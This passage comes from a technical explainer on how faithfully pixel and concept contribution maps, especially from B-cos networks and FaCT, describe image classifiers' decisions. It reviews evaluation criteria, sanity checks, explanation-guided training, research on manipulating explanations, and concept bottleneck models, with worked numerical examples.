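- Comparisons: which altered inputs to set beside the original.
- Assessment: what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour.
- Aggregation: how to combine the results into one score.

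In the missing-patch test, the comparisons are the 16 damaged photographs. The assessment pairs each drop in the logit with the map's score for the missing patch, and the aggregation is the rank correlation across these pairs. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published criteria in terms of comparisons, assessment and aggregation. They exclude tests that retrain or alter the model because the description covers only changes to the input.

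They also prove that three of the criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features, which we can think of as patches. The full image scores 20, and deleting one patch lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the patch. The patches interact, so the first two alone together score 1, the second and third together score 7, and the last two together score 6. The table compares three explanations of this image.

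| Scores for the four patches | Squared error for single deletions (low is good) | Drop when only the top two patches remain (low is good) | Drop when the top two patches are missing (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single patch but does worst on the other two tests, because its top patches have almost no effect without the rest. The criteria rank the explanations differently here even though we know exactly how the model behaves, so better measurement would not settle which explanation is best.

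None of these explanations is exact, since their scores don't sum to 20, but the same thing can happen with two exact maps. For the B-cos unit with input (0.6, 0.8), the B-cos map predicts that the output will drop by 0.36 if we delete the first pixel and by 0 if we delete the second. Gradient times input predicts drops of about 0.59 and −0.23. Deleting the first pixel actually lowers the output by 0.36, and deleting the second raises it by 0.24. The table shows the error in each prediction.

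| Comparison and assessment | B-cos map | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel set to zero | 0 | 0.23 |
| Second pixel set to zero | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Both tests, average error | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Both tests, average squared error | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The B-cos map predicts the effect of deleting the first pixel more accurately, and the gradient map does better for the second. Across both deletions, the maps have the same average error, but the gradient map has a slightly lower squared error because squaring gives more weight to the B-cos map's one large mistake. If we delete only the top-ranked pixel, both maps get the same comprehensiveness score because both rank the first pixel higher.

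Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion should depend on what the explanation will be used for. Someone who wants to rule out that a classifier relies on the background needs to know that the areas left blank on the map don't affect the output. The relevant test is to change those areas of the image and check whether the output stays the same. The usual deletion test can't show this because it deletes the highlighted pixels instead.

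### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

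The results for input times gradient are the most relevant to B-cos maps, which also multiply weights by the image. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original almost immediately, but their sizes remained related to it. Multiplying an image by random numbers has a similar effect, because pixels near zero stay near zero whatever the weights are.

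The randomisation test can expose a map that is exact but whose pattern does not depend on the model's weights. In the two-layer B-cos example with input (0.6, 0.8), the two pixels contributed 0.21 and 0.51 to a logit of 0.72. Replacing the last unit's weights (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, −0.6) changes the contributions to 0.04 and −0.05, and the logit to −0.01. The B-cos map is exact both times and changes completely, as it should. The invented map of squared pixel values is also exact both times, but its pattern stays the same.

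A B-cos contribution map should pass a randomisation test more easily than an input-times-gradient map of an ordinary network, because no pixel's six values are all zero. The colour pictures seem more likely to fail. They leave out pixels with negative contributions, so a scrambled network might still produce a faint copy of the photograph. A quick experiment could settle this, but there seems to be no published randomisation test of a B-cos or CoDA image classifier.

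Passing the test would not prove much. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that a noisy explanation can score well because noise changes every time. It also shows that scrambling the upper layers changes some of the network's activity only mildly, so a good explanation may rightly stay somewhat similar. A map that passes can still fail to show the effect of the litter box, since the test checks only that the map depends on the weights.

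### Attacks and other missing tests

Deliberate attacks are a harsher test. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists the ten most common ones. Some alter the image slightly so that the explanation changes but the prediction does not, and others alter the model.

The attack by Lerma and Lucas, which added the same number to every logit, would be easier to notice in a B-cos network, because the network's probabilities would change even though the winning class would not. But exactness doesn't prevent an attack on the image, because the contributions can move from one part of the picture to another and still sum to the logit. No published attack seems to target the explanations of B-cos image classifiers, so nobody knows how much the image would have to change.

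The tests on altered images also cover only some of these networks. Both benchmarks by Hesse and colleagues used a B-cos ResNet-50, and the developers' own group ran the deletion tests on B-cos transformers. For networks converted by B-cosification, Arya and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by the grid pointing game. The chest X-ray study by Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues measured whether the maps fell inside the doctors' boxes, but not whether removing the highlighted tissue would change the diagnosis.

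## What happens when training pushes the explanation towards the object?

The tests so far checked the maps of networks that were already trained. Researchers can also influence the explanation during training by adding a term to the loss that scores it. Some of these terms make the network's gradients resemble images. Others penalise evidence that falls outside boxes or outlines drawn by people. Neither approach needs a special architecture, unlike B-cos networks, whose units are designed to encourage alignment.

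A loss term that pushes the explanation towards the object improves the network's decision only if the network stops relying on the background. The network can also satisfy the term while still relying on the background in a way that the map doesn't show.

### Robust classifiers have image-like gradients

Gradients can come to resemble images even when nobody trains them to, as they do in the adversarially trained networks described earlier. Etmann and colleagues explain this with two quantities. The robustness of a decision is the length of the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class. The alignment between image and gradient is

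α(x) = |x · ∇y(x)| / ‖∇y(x)‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, robustness equals the alignment between the image and the gradient. Both are the length of the image times the absolute value of the cosine between the image and the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, alignment equals an approximate version of robustness, provided the gradient is that of the difference between the highest logit and its closest competing logit.

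This equality holds whether or not the classifier is right. In the two-pixel example, the pixels are s + d and d, where s is the signal and d is the distractor. Suppose the classifier has to tell whether s is positive, and the pixels are 3 and 2. The correct weights, (1, −1), have an alignment of 0.71. The weights (1, 0) have an alignment of 3, so their decision is about four times as robust. But at s = 1 and d = −2, the pixels are −1 and −2, and the weights (1, 0) get the sign of s wrong.

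Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on the gradient of the loss, which makes the networks more robust. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. But across images within a single network, alignment and robustness showed no visible correlation, so a well-aligned gradient for a particular photograph does not mean that the network's decision about it is robust.

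More than one training method produces the effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found it in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the image.

### Training the gradients directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks to have image-like gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and measured whether the networks became robust. Their loss is

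loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ [1 − cos(∇y_c, g_c)]

The sum runs over all classes, g_c is the gradient that class c should have, and λ sets the strength of the term. Nobody knows the right gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest is a picture of class c minus the current image, which is the direction the image would have to move to become that picture. The most elaborate comes from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This substitute is the direction that makes an image a more realistic member of class c, minus the direction that makes it more realistic in general.

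The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each image by a vector of length 0.5 at most.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% |

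The added term clearly changed the networks' behaviour and not just their gradients. It was also expensive, costing 12 to 15 points of accuracy on unaltered images. (A small vision transformer was an exception. Its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.8% with the diffusion gradients, perhaps because transformers need extra constraints when they learn from so few images.)

In the second row, the target for each class was one arbitrary training picture, background included, and nothing in the loss singled out the object. The networks still became far more robust. We therefore can't infer from robustness that the gradients mark the object's features, because training had made these gradients point towards whatever picture the researchers chose.

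### Why robustness might remove the noise

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and we can picture them as a curved surface, or manifold, in a much larger space. A small change to an image can move it along this surface, towards another realistic image, or off the surface, in which case the change looks like noise.

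A classifier is off-manifold robust if changes off the manifold affect its output much less than changes in general. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, the share of the effect that comes from off-manifold changes equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. Suppose images have only two pixels, which are equal in every realistic image, and the gradient is (3, 1). It splits into (2, 2), which lies along the manifold, and (1, −1), which points off it. Their squared lengths are 8 and 2, so the off-manifold share is 2/10, or 20%. If training reduced this share to zero, the gradient would lie entirely along the manifold and would look like a difference between two realistic images.

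Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it mostly removes sensitivity to off-manifold changes, because the network needs sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart. Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this account. As they strengthened the robustness term, the networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while accuracy held up and the gradients grew more similar to those of a diffusion model. Beyond a certain point, the networks also lost sensitivity along the manifold, and then accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less image-like again.

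They also claim that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the signal and not the distractor, which they define as a set of pixels whose values are independent of the class. The second pixel in the two-pixel example meets this definition, yet the ideal classifier gives it a weight of −1 to cancel the distractor in the first. The claim can therefore hold only if the distractor is also independent of the signal pixels, as when a random background surrounds an object without affecting how the object looks. Robustness can explain why noise disappears from the gradient, but it does not solve the distractor problem.

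### Penalising evidence in the wrong place

None of these methods knows where the object is. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, supply this information as a mask A for each training image, with 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. They add the following penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ Σ (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ log p_c)²

The inner sum runs over the classes and the outer sum over the pixels d. The penalty shrinks gradients in the irrelevant areas but does not require large gradients on the object, because a confident classifier can have small gradients everywhere.

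Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. With the penalty on the square, the network reached about 96% on the test images, the same as when it was trained on normal digits. It had stopped using the square, since otherwise the random shades would have lowered its test accuracy.

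In a second test, small coloured images could be classified equally well by either of two rules, one based on the corners and one on the top row. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. A penalty on the corners made them learn the top-row rule, and masks for 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, were enough if every training step included them.

The penalty can also miss a dependence, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. In the earlier classifier with the logit 6 × min(cat, box), it would miss the litter box whenever the box is even slightly more visible than the cat.

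### Guiding the maps with boxes

The largest comparison of such methods is *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023). It covers three kinds of ResNet-50, each with its own type of map: ordinary networks with input times gradient, the bias-free networks of Hesse and colleagues with Integrated Gradients, and B-cos networks with their contribution maps. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC and COCO, where one picture can contain several classes of object. For each training image, the loss included a penalty on the map for one class present in the image, using boxes around the objects as the guide.

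Rao and colleagues compared four penalties:

- Energy: minus the share of the positive contribution that falls inside the box.
- L1: the average gap between the box (1 inside, 0 outside) and the positive contributions, scaled so that the largest is 1.
- PPCE (per-pixel cross-entropy): a penalty for low contributions inside the box, which ignores everything outside it.
- RRR*: the sum of the squared contributions outside the box, again after scaling. It adapts the penalty of Ross and colleagues to any kind of map.

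A four-pixel map with two pixels inside the box is enough to show how they differ. All the maps in the table are exact explanations of the same logit, 4. Lower values are better.

| Inside the box | Outside | Energy | L1 | PPCE | RRR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2, −2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 2, 2 | 2, −2 | −0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0 |
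| 3, 3 | 0, −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the positive contributions are 3, 1 and 2. They sum to 6, with 4 inside the box, so the energy loss is −4/6. PPCE scores the second map well despite its large positive contribution outside the box. L1 and PPCE score the third map better than the fourth because they reward filling the box evenly, whereas the energy loss penalizes neither. Rewarding an evenly filled box is a problem because a box around a cat also contains some carpet. The last map gets a perfect energy score despite a contribution of −2 outside the box, so the energy loss does not stop a network from using the background as evidence against a class.

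The results follow from these definitions. Training with the energy loss gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the share of the map inside the boxes, and L1 gave the best overlap between map and box. Rao and colleagues trained without object outlines but used those available for some VOC test images to score the maps. With the energy loss, a larger share of the contributions inside the boxes lay on the object itself than with L1.

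B-cos networks gained the most from pixel-level guidance. The table shows the best share each type of network reached on VOC, together with its F1 score, which combines how many of the objects a classifier finds with how many of its answers are right.

| Network | Share inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Without biases | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary | 55.8% | 69.0% |

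The guidance needs few annotations. With boxes for 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, the share rose by up to 23 points while the F1 score fell by 0.3. (Lobet and Chiaromonte also used 25 marked images for their best PiNet maps.) Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% during training hardly changed the results with the energy loss but made those with the L1 loss markedly worse.

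Better-placed maps mostly came with lower accuracy. There were exceptions, such as a bias-free network whose share rose by 7.2 points and F1 score by 1.4. But VOC's test photographs have the same kinds of background as its training photographs, so we can't tell from these figures whether guidance stops a network from relying on a shortcut.

### Birds on the wrong background

To test this, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, which combines birds with new backgrounds. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but in the test images each kind of bird appears equally often on both. 1% of the training images had boxes. The table shows accuracy with the energy loss applied to either the pixel map or the map of the last convolutional layer.

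| Network | Guidance | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | none | 43.4% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | pixels | 56.1% | 40.4% | 71.2% |
| B-cos | last layer | 53.1% | 41.0% | 71.1% |
| Without biases | none | 38.6% | 39.8% | 69.1% |
| Without biases | pixels | 49.2% | 47.0% | 73.1% |
| Without biases | last layer | 54.2% | 42.5% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary | none | 53.7% | 39.6% | 70.8% |
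| Ordinary | pixels | 47.9% | 42.4% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary | last layer | 60.7% | 56.1% | 78.1% |

The often-quoted result is the rise in accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1% for waterbirds on land, which Rao and colleagues call the worst group. For the B-cos network, however, landbirds on water were the harder group, and guidance raised accuracy on them by only about three percentage points. The guided network still classified most landbirds on water as waterbirds, so the background still determined many of its predictions.

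But guidance does influence the decision. In a second version of the experiment, the task was to name the background, and the loss rewarded evidence outside the box. The B-cos network learned to rely more on the background from the same training images, and its accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 56.6% to 62.8%.

The comparison also gives some evidence that exact maps are better targets for training. Guiding the pixel map improved accuracy on waterbirds on land by 12.7 points for the B-cos network and 10.6 for the network without biases, both of which have exact maps. It lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for the ordinary network, whose pixel map omits the biases. We would expect this if training can change an inexact map without changing the decision. But the evidence is thin, because the guided results are averages of four runs, some of which differed widely, and the best classifier in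 the table is the ordinary network with guidance at its last layer.

The planted-shortcut experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues also suggest that guidance moves maps more easily than decisions.

### Training a map to mislead

Someone who wants to hide a shortcut can use the same technique. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers with a loss that, like Rao and colleagues', combined a classification term with a penalty on the heatmap. They chose the penalty to make the heatmaps wrong. One version made the heatmaps highlight the border of every image. Another swapped the heatmaps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images containing both. Top-five accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

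The false heatmaps also appeared on new images, and manipulating one explanation method caused others to produce false heatmaps too. Grad-CAM was among the methods affected, although it passes the test in which researchers scramble the network's weights.

In another example, a classifier predicted people's income, and its explanation gave high scores to race and sex. After the manipulation, these scores vanished while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Equal accuracy does not prove that the classifier still used race and sex, because other details about a person can carry the same information. Testing this would require changing those two entries and checking whether the prediction changes.

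An image can also be the target. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and searched for a barely visible change to the picture that minimises

loss = ‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ ‖y(x′) − y(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, x′ the altered picture and y the network's output. They made the heatmap of a dog look like the heatmap of a cat while the output stayed almost constant. This worked for all six methods they tried, including input times gradient and PatternAttribution.

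They trace the problem to the sharp bends in a ReLU network's output, where a tiny change in the input can change the gradient's direction. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve while computing the explanation made the attack much harder. However, the explanation then describes the smoothed network, so the contributions no longer sum to the original network's logit.

### Are exact maps better protected?

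*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proves a general result about manipulation by training.

The central theorem of this 2020 paper is that if we know a function's values only on a surface, such as the manifold of realistic images, we can extend it to the surrounding space and freely choose how it changes in directions that leave the surface. Two networks can therefore agree on every realistic image and still have very different gradients.

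An exact explanation can move towards the object without any change in the logits on the available images. Suppose pixel x₁ shows a cat and pixel x₂ a litter box, and the two are equal in every available image. The formulas 6x₁, 6x₂ and 10x₁ − 4x₂ then always give the same logit. At (1, 1), their contributions are (6, 0), (0, 6) and (10, −4), and all three maps are exact. The maps are also faithful, because the first classifier would recognise a cat without a litter box and the second would not. Training that moved a network from the second formula to the first would be a real improvement, but confirming it would require pictures that show one without the other.

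An exact map is less reliable when people look at only one class. Consider a linear classifier and a photograph of a wolf in the snow:

| Class | Wolf's pixels | Snow | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Husky | 3 | −4 | −1 |

The map for "wolf" lies entirely on the wolf, so its energy loss is perfect. Without the snow, however, "husky" would win by 3 to 2. The snow changes the prediction to "wolf" by lowering the "husky" logit, and a penalty on the map of the correct class alone doesn't measure this effect. A map of the "wolf" logit minus the "husky" logit would show it, with −1 for the wolf and 4 for the snow. The penalty of Ross and colleagues would also penalize it, because that penalty includes every class.

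In a dynamic linear network, the background can also affect the logit by changing the coefficients. The small B-cos network whose map gave the litter box a contribution of zero also has a perfect energy loss, even though its logit depends on the box. Exactness therefore makes it harder to hide a dependence in a linear classifier, if someone checks all the classes, but not necessarily in a deep network. Heo and colleagues ran their image experiments on ordinary networks, so their results don't show how easily training could make an exact map misleading.

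### Explanations based on altered images

Some recent methods avoid this weakness by training on explanations that come from covering parts of the image. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which uses such explanations as training constraints, defines them as a ranking of image regions. The best ranking is the one that maximises

F(S₁) + F(S₂) + … + F(Sₙ)

where S_r contains the top r regions and F measures how well they support the decision on their own. If F is the probability of "cat" for the three-patch picture in the previous section, the order head, body, wall scores 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.5, while wall, body, head scores 1.4. A classifier that needs the litter box can't hide it as easily from this kind of explanation, because the cat alone would get a low value.

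Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use a similar search to make networks rely on the same evidence when an image is flipped or rotated. They object to earlier methods that only made the heatmaps of the two versions match, since matching heatmaps need not mean matching reasons. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the original image into regions, and repeatedly add the region that best supports the prediction.
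2. Stop when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7.
3. Flip or rotate the image, and train the network so that the same search would pick the corresponding regions in the same order.

This training needs no human annotations. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the stability of a vision transformer's explanations rose from 0.14 to 0.27, its insertion score improved by 52.1% and its deletion score by 62.2%, while accuracy fell by 0.28 points. The effect on decisions was much smaller. On the full ImageNet, average accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt. The large gains in insertion and deletion are partly expected, because the search rewards regions that support the prediction on their own and weaken it when removed, which is nearly what those two tests measure.

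Boxes and outlines can be wrong. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, present theoretical and experimental evidence that poor guidance can make a classifier worse. Their method, ALIGN, therefore learns its own masks. It alternates between training a second network to mark informative regions and training the classifier to keep its heatmaps within them. They report higher accuracy than six other methods on two collections of photographs, on both familiar and new kinds of image. Including new kinds of image tests the classifier's decisions as well as its heatmaps. But a learned mask marks what is useful for the task, so it may include the background if the background is useful in every training picture.

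### When the background is legitimate evidence

All methods that use boxes assume that the evidence for a class lies on the object. This is reasonable when the evidence outside the object is a grey square in the corner of a digit image, but less so when it is the water around a gondola. Gondolas are nearly always on water, and a person looking at a blurred photograph would also use the water to recognise one.

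Rao and colleagues give the loss of helpful context as one reason for the trade-off between maps and accuracy. Their unguided network treated a person as evidence for a bicycle, and guidance suppressed this. People often ride bicycles in the test photographs too, so the guided network lost a useful clue. In such a case, a map that extends beyond the object may be faithful to a sensible decision, and training would make the map neater but the decision worse.

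The same difficulty arises in Srinivas and colleagues' theory, which requires part of the image, the distractor, to be independent of the class. In a dataset with many varied classes, every part of the background may be informative about the class, so there is no distractor to remove. Even an ideal classifier's gradient could then cover the entire image.

Whether context should count as evidence depends on where people will use the classifier. Water is good evidence for a gondola in holiday photographs, but not in a museum that displays gondolas indoors. A box drawn around the boat doesn't show which correlations will still hold where the classifier is used, so someone has to decide this before training begins, and then test the network on pictures where the other correlations don't hold.

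## Can the maps be tied to concepts people can name?

A contribution map shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not which features there the network used. *FaCT* describes a basketball photograph that a network classified as volleyball. The contribution maps for the two classes did not explain the mistake, because the network could have been responding to the ball, the jerseys or the players' limbs, which appear in both sports.

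A layer of concepts between the pixels and the classes can separate these possibilities. A concept is an internal feature meant to stand for something people can name, such as a wheel. The explanation then shows how much each concept added to the logit and which pixels activated it.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers that work in two stages:

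c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the image, c is a list of concept scores, and y is the prediction. People choose the concepts in advance and label the training images with them. The prediction depends on the image only through c, so a user can correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes.

Koh and colleagues' main test with photographs used CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. It used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes. The labels for individual pictures were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged.

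With both stages trained together, the model identified the right species in 80.1% of the test pictures, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. Training the stages separately gave about 76%. The jointly trained model also predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly, which seems to show that it had learned them.

### Do the scores depend on the named part?

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used Integrated Gradients and similar methods to see which pixels affected the model's prediction of each concept. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg color" missed the leg. They concede that such heatmaps may be ill-suited to concepts.

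Removing the part that a concept names is a more direct test. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) show a picture of a bird for which a model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%. After they removed the bird's head, the probability was still 82.7%.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) did this systematically in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They blacked out either the part of the image that a concept refers to or the part that belongs to an unrelated concept, and measured how much the first concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed on average. The second dataset, COCO, contains everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

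| Model | Birds: named part | Birds: unrelated part | COCO: named object | COCO: unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part was missing. In the newer models in the last two rows, the scores hardly change when the named part disappears, so they can't depend much on that part. Raman and colleagues see some promise in these models because their scores also change little when an unrelated part disappears.

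Raman and colleagues also tested artificial images of triangles and squares, in which the shape at one position gave no information about the others. The models classified every concept correctly, but deliberately chosen changes to pixels outside a concept's region could still move its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. The test is severe because its main version set no limit on how much those pixels could change.

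### The labels are part of the problem

The concept labels on CUB encourage a shortcut because they are the same for every picture of a species. A network that recognises the species from the bird's head can predict the colour of the tail without using the part of the image that shows it.

The bird collection also records which attributes one online worker saw in each picture. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these records agree with the species-wide labels in only about 82% of cases. A model that predicted only the attributes visible in each picture would therefore score about 82% on the species-wide labels. Scores of 95% or more suggest that the model predicts attributes that aren't visible, although some of the disagreement between the records and the labels comes from the workers' mistakes.

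To find out where the evidence came from, Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept model on features from BagNet, each computed from one small patch of the image. The position of a concept's highest score identifies the patch that produced it. With species-wide labels, this patch was near the head for 80% of head concepts, but near the body for only 18% of body concepts. With labels for individual pictures, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. The figures for tail and leg concepts remained low, at 8% and 4%.

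Better data can solve the problem in simpler settings. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary bottleneck models on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept per card. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. When the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, the models could not learn which pixels belonged to which concept.

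Marking a few positions also helps. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) trained a model to attend to separate parts of the bird. With body parts marked on fewer than 1% of the training pictures, the model reached about three-quarters of the pointing accuracy it had with full marking. Classification accuracy barely changed, so it could not show whether the concepts were in the right place.

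### Scores that carry extra information

A concept score can also contain information that its name does not suggest, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the correct answers could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

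This is possible because the scores are probabilities. One digit may look slightly more like a 4 than another does, and the second network can use that difference.

Joint training makes leakage worse, because the network can adjust its concept scores to suit the final task. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave an average error of 0.80, while a jointly trained model with only that concept reached 0.44. With all ten concepts, the joint model reached 0.42, so that one score already contained nearly all the information the model used.

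Some models, such as concept embedding models, give each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, and predict the class from the lists rather than the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part a concept refers to, a concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a person could not have explained these changes from the scores.

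Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. They found that the true concept labels for each picture identify the bird species only about 37% of the time, so an accurate classifier needs other information. But if a user reads "curved beak" as the reason for a prediction, the "curved beak" score should depend on the beak.

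### FaCT: concepts found inside a B-cos network

FaCT, which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics published in October 2025, looks for concepts in the features of a trained B-cos network instead of starting from a list of named concepts.

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the features at each image position into 8,192 or 16,384 concept activations and keeps only the largest, usually 16 or 32. Its decoder rebuilds the features from these activations. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the features accurately, so it has to learn patterns that can describe each position using only a few of them.

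FaCT inserts the autoencoder into the network, and the later layers receive only the rebuilt features. The calculation for one image position is

F = W₁(x)x

u = K·E·F

F′ = D·u

logit = w·F′

Here F is the list of features, E the encoder, u the concept activations and D the decoder. K is a mask of ones and zeros that drops negative activations and all but the largest ones. The later layers reduce to the weights w for this image. If d_k is the column of D for concept k, then

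logit = Σ (w·d_k) × u_k

Each term is one concept's contribution, and the terms sum to the logit. For the other half of the explanation, we combine the first two steps:

u = [K·E·W₁(x)]x

Each row of the matrix in brackets is a linear map from the pixels to one concept. Both sums are exact only because the autoencoder, like the rest of the network, has no bias terms.

### A school bus with two concepts

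An invented example shows both sums. A photograph of a school bus has three regions: a tyre, yellow paint and road. The first layers turn the photograph into two features with values 3 and 1.

The encoder computes "wheel" as the first feature minus the second, and "yellow" as the second feature. For the features (3, 1), their activations are 2 and 1. The decoder adds (1, 0) for each unit of wheel and (1, 1) for each unit of yellow, which gives back (3, 1).

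Suppose the later layers give the features weights of 0.5 and 1, so the logit for "school bus" is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Each unit of wheel then adds 0.5 to the logit and each unit of yellow adds 1.5, so wheel contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and yellow contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5.

We can also trace the concepts back to the regions. If the tyre contributes 1.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second, the paint contributes 1 to each, and the road contributes 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second, the result is as follows.

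| | Tyre | Paint | Road | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of "wheel" | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Activation of "yellow" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel's contribution to the logit | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Yellow's contribution to the logit | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary contribution map | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A pixel map would show only the last row. The concept rows also show that the road counts because it helps activate "wheel", which readers couldn't tell from the concept's name alone.

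### What exactness gains

Earlier methods that find concepts in a trained network also rebuild its features, but the network still uses the originals. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) point out that the concept contributions then describe the rebuilt model, whose output may differ from the original's. They prove that the summed contributions differ from the original model's output by at most the difference between the two models' outputs plus the amount by which the contributions fail to add up to the rebuilt model's output.

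FaCT avoids both by using the rebuilt model as the classifier. Its accuracy on ImageNet is less than three percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks, and it takes at most a few hundredths of a second longer per hundred images.

As with pixels, even if the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit, deleting a concept may not lower the logit by that concept's contribution. Kůr and colleagues prove that it does if everything after the concepts is a fixed weighted sum plus a constant. FaCT doesn't meet this condition because its later layers contain B-cos units, whose effective weights can change when a concept is deleted.

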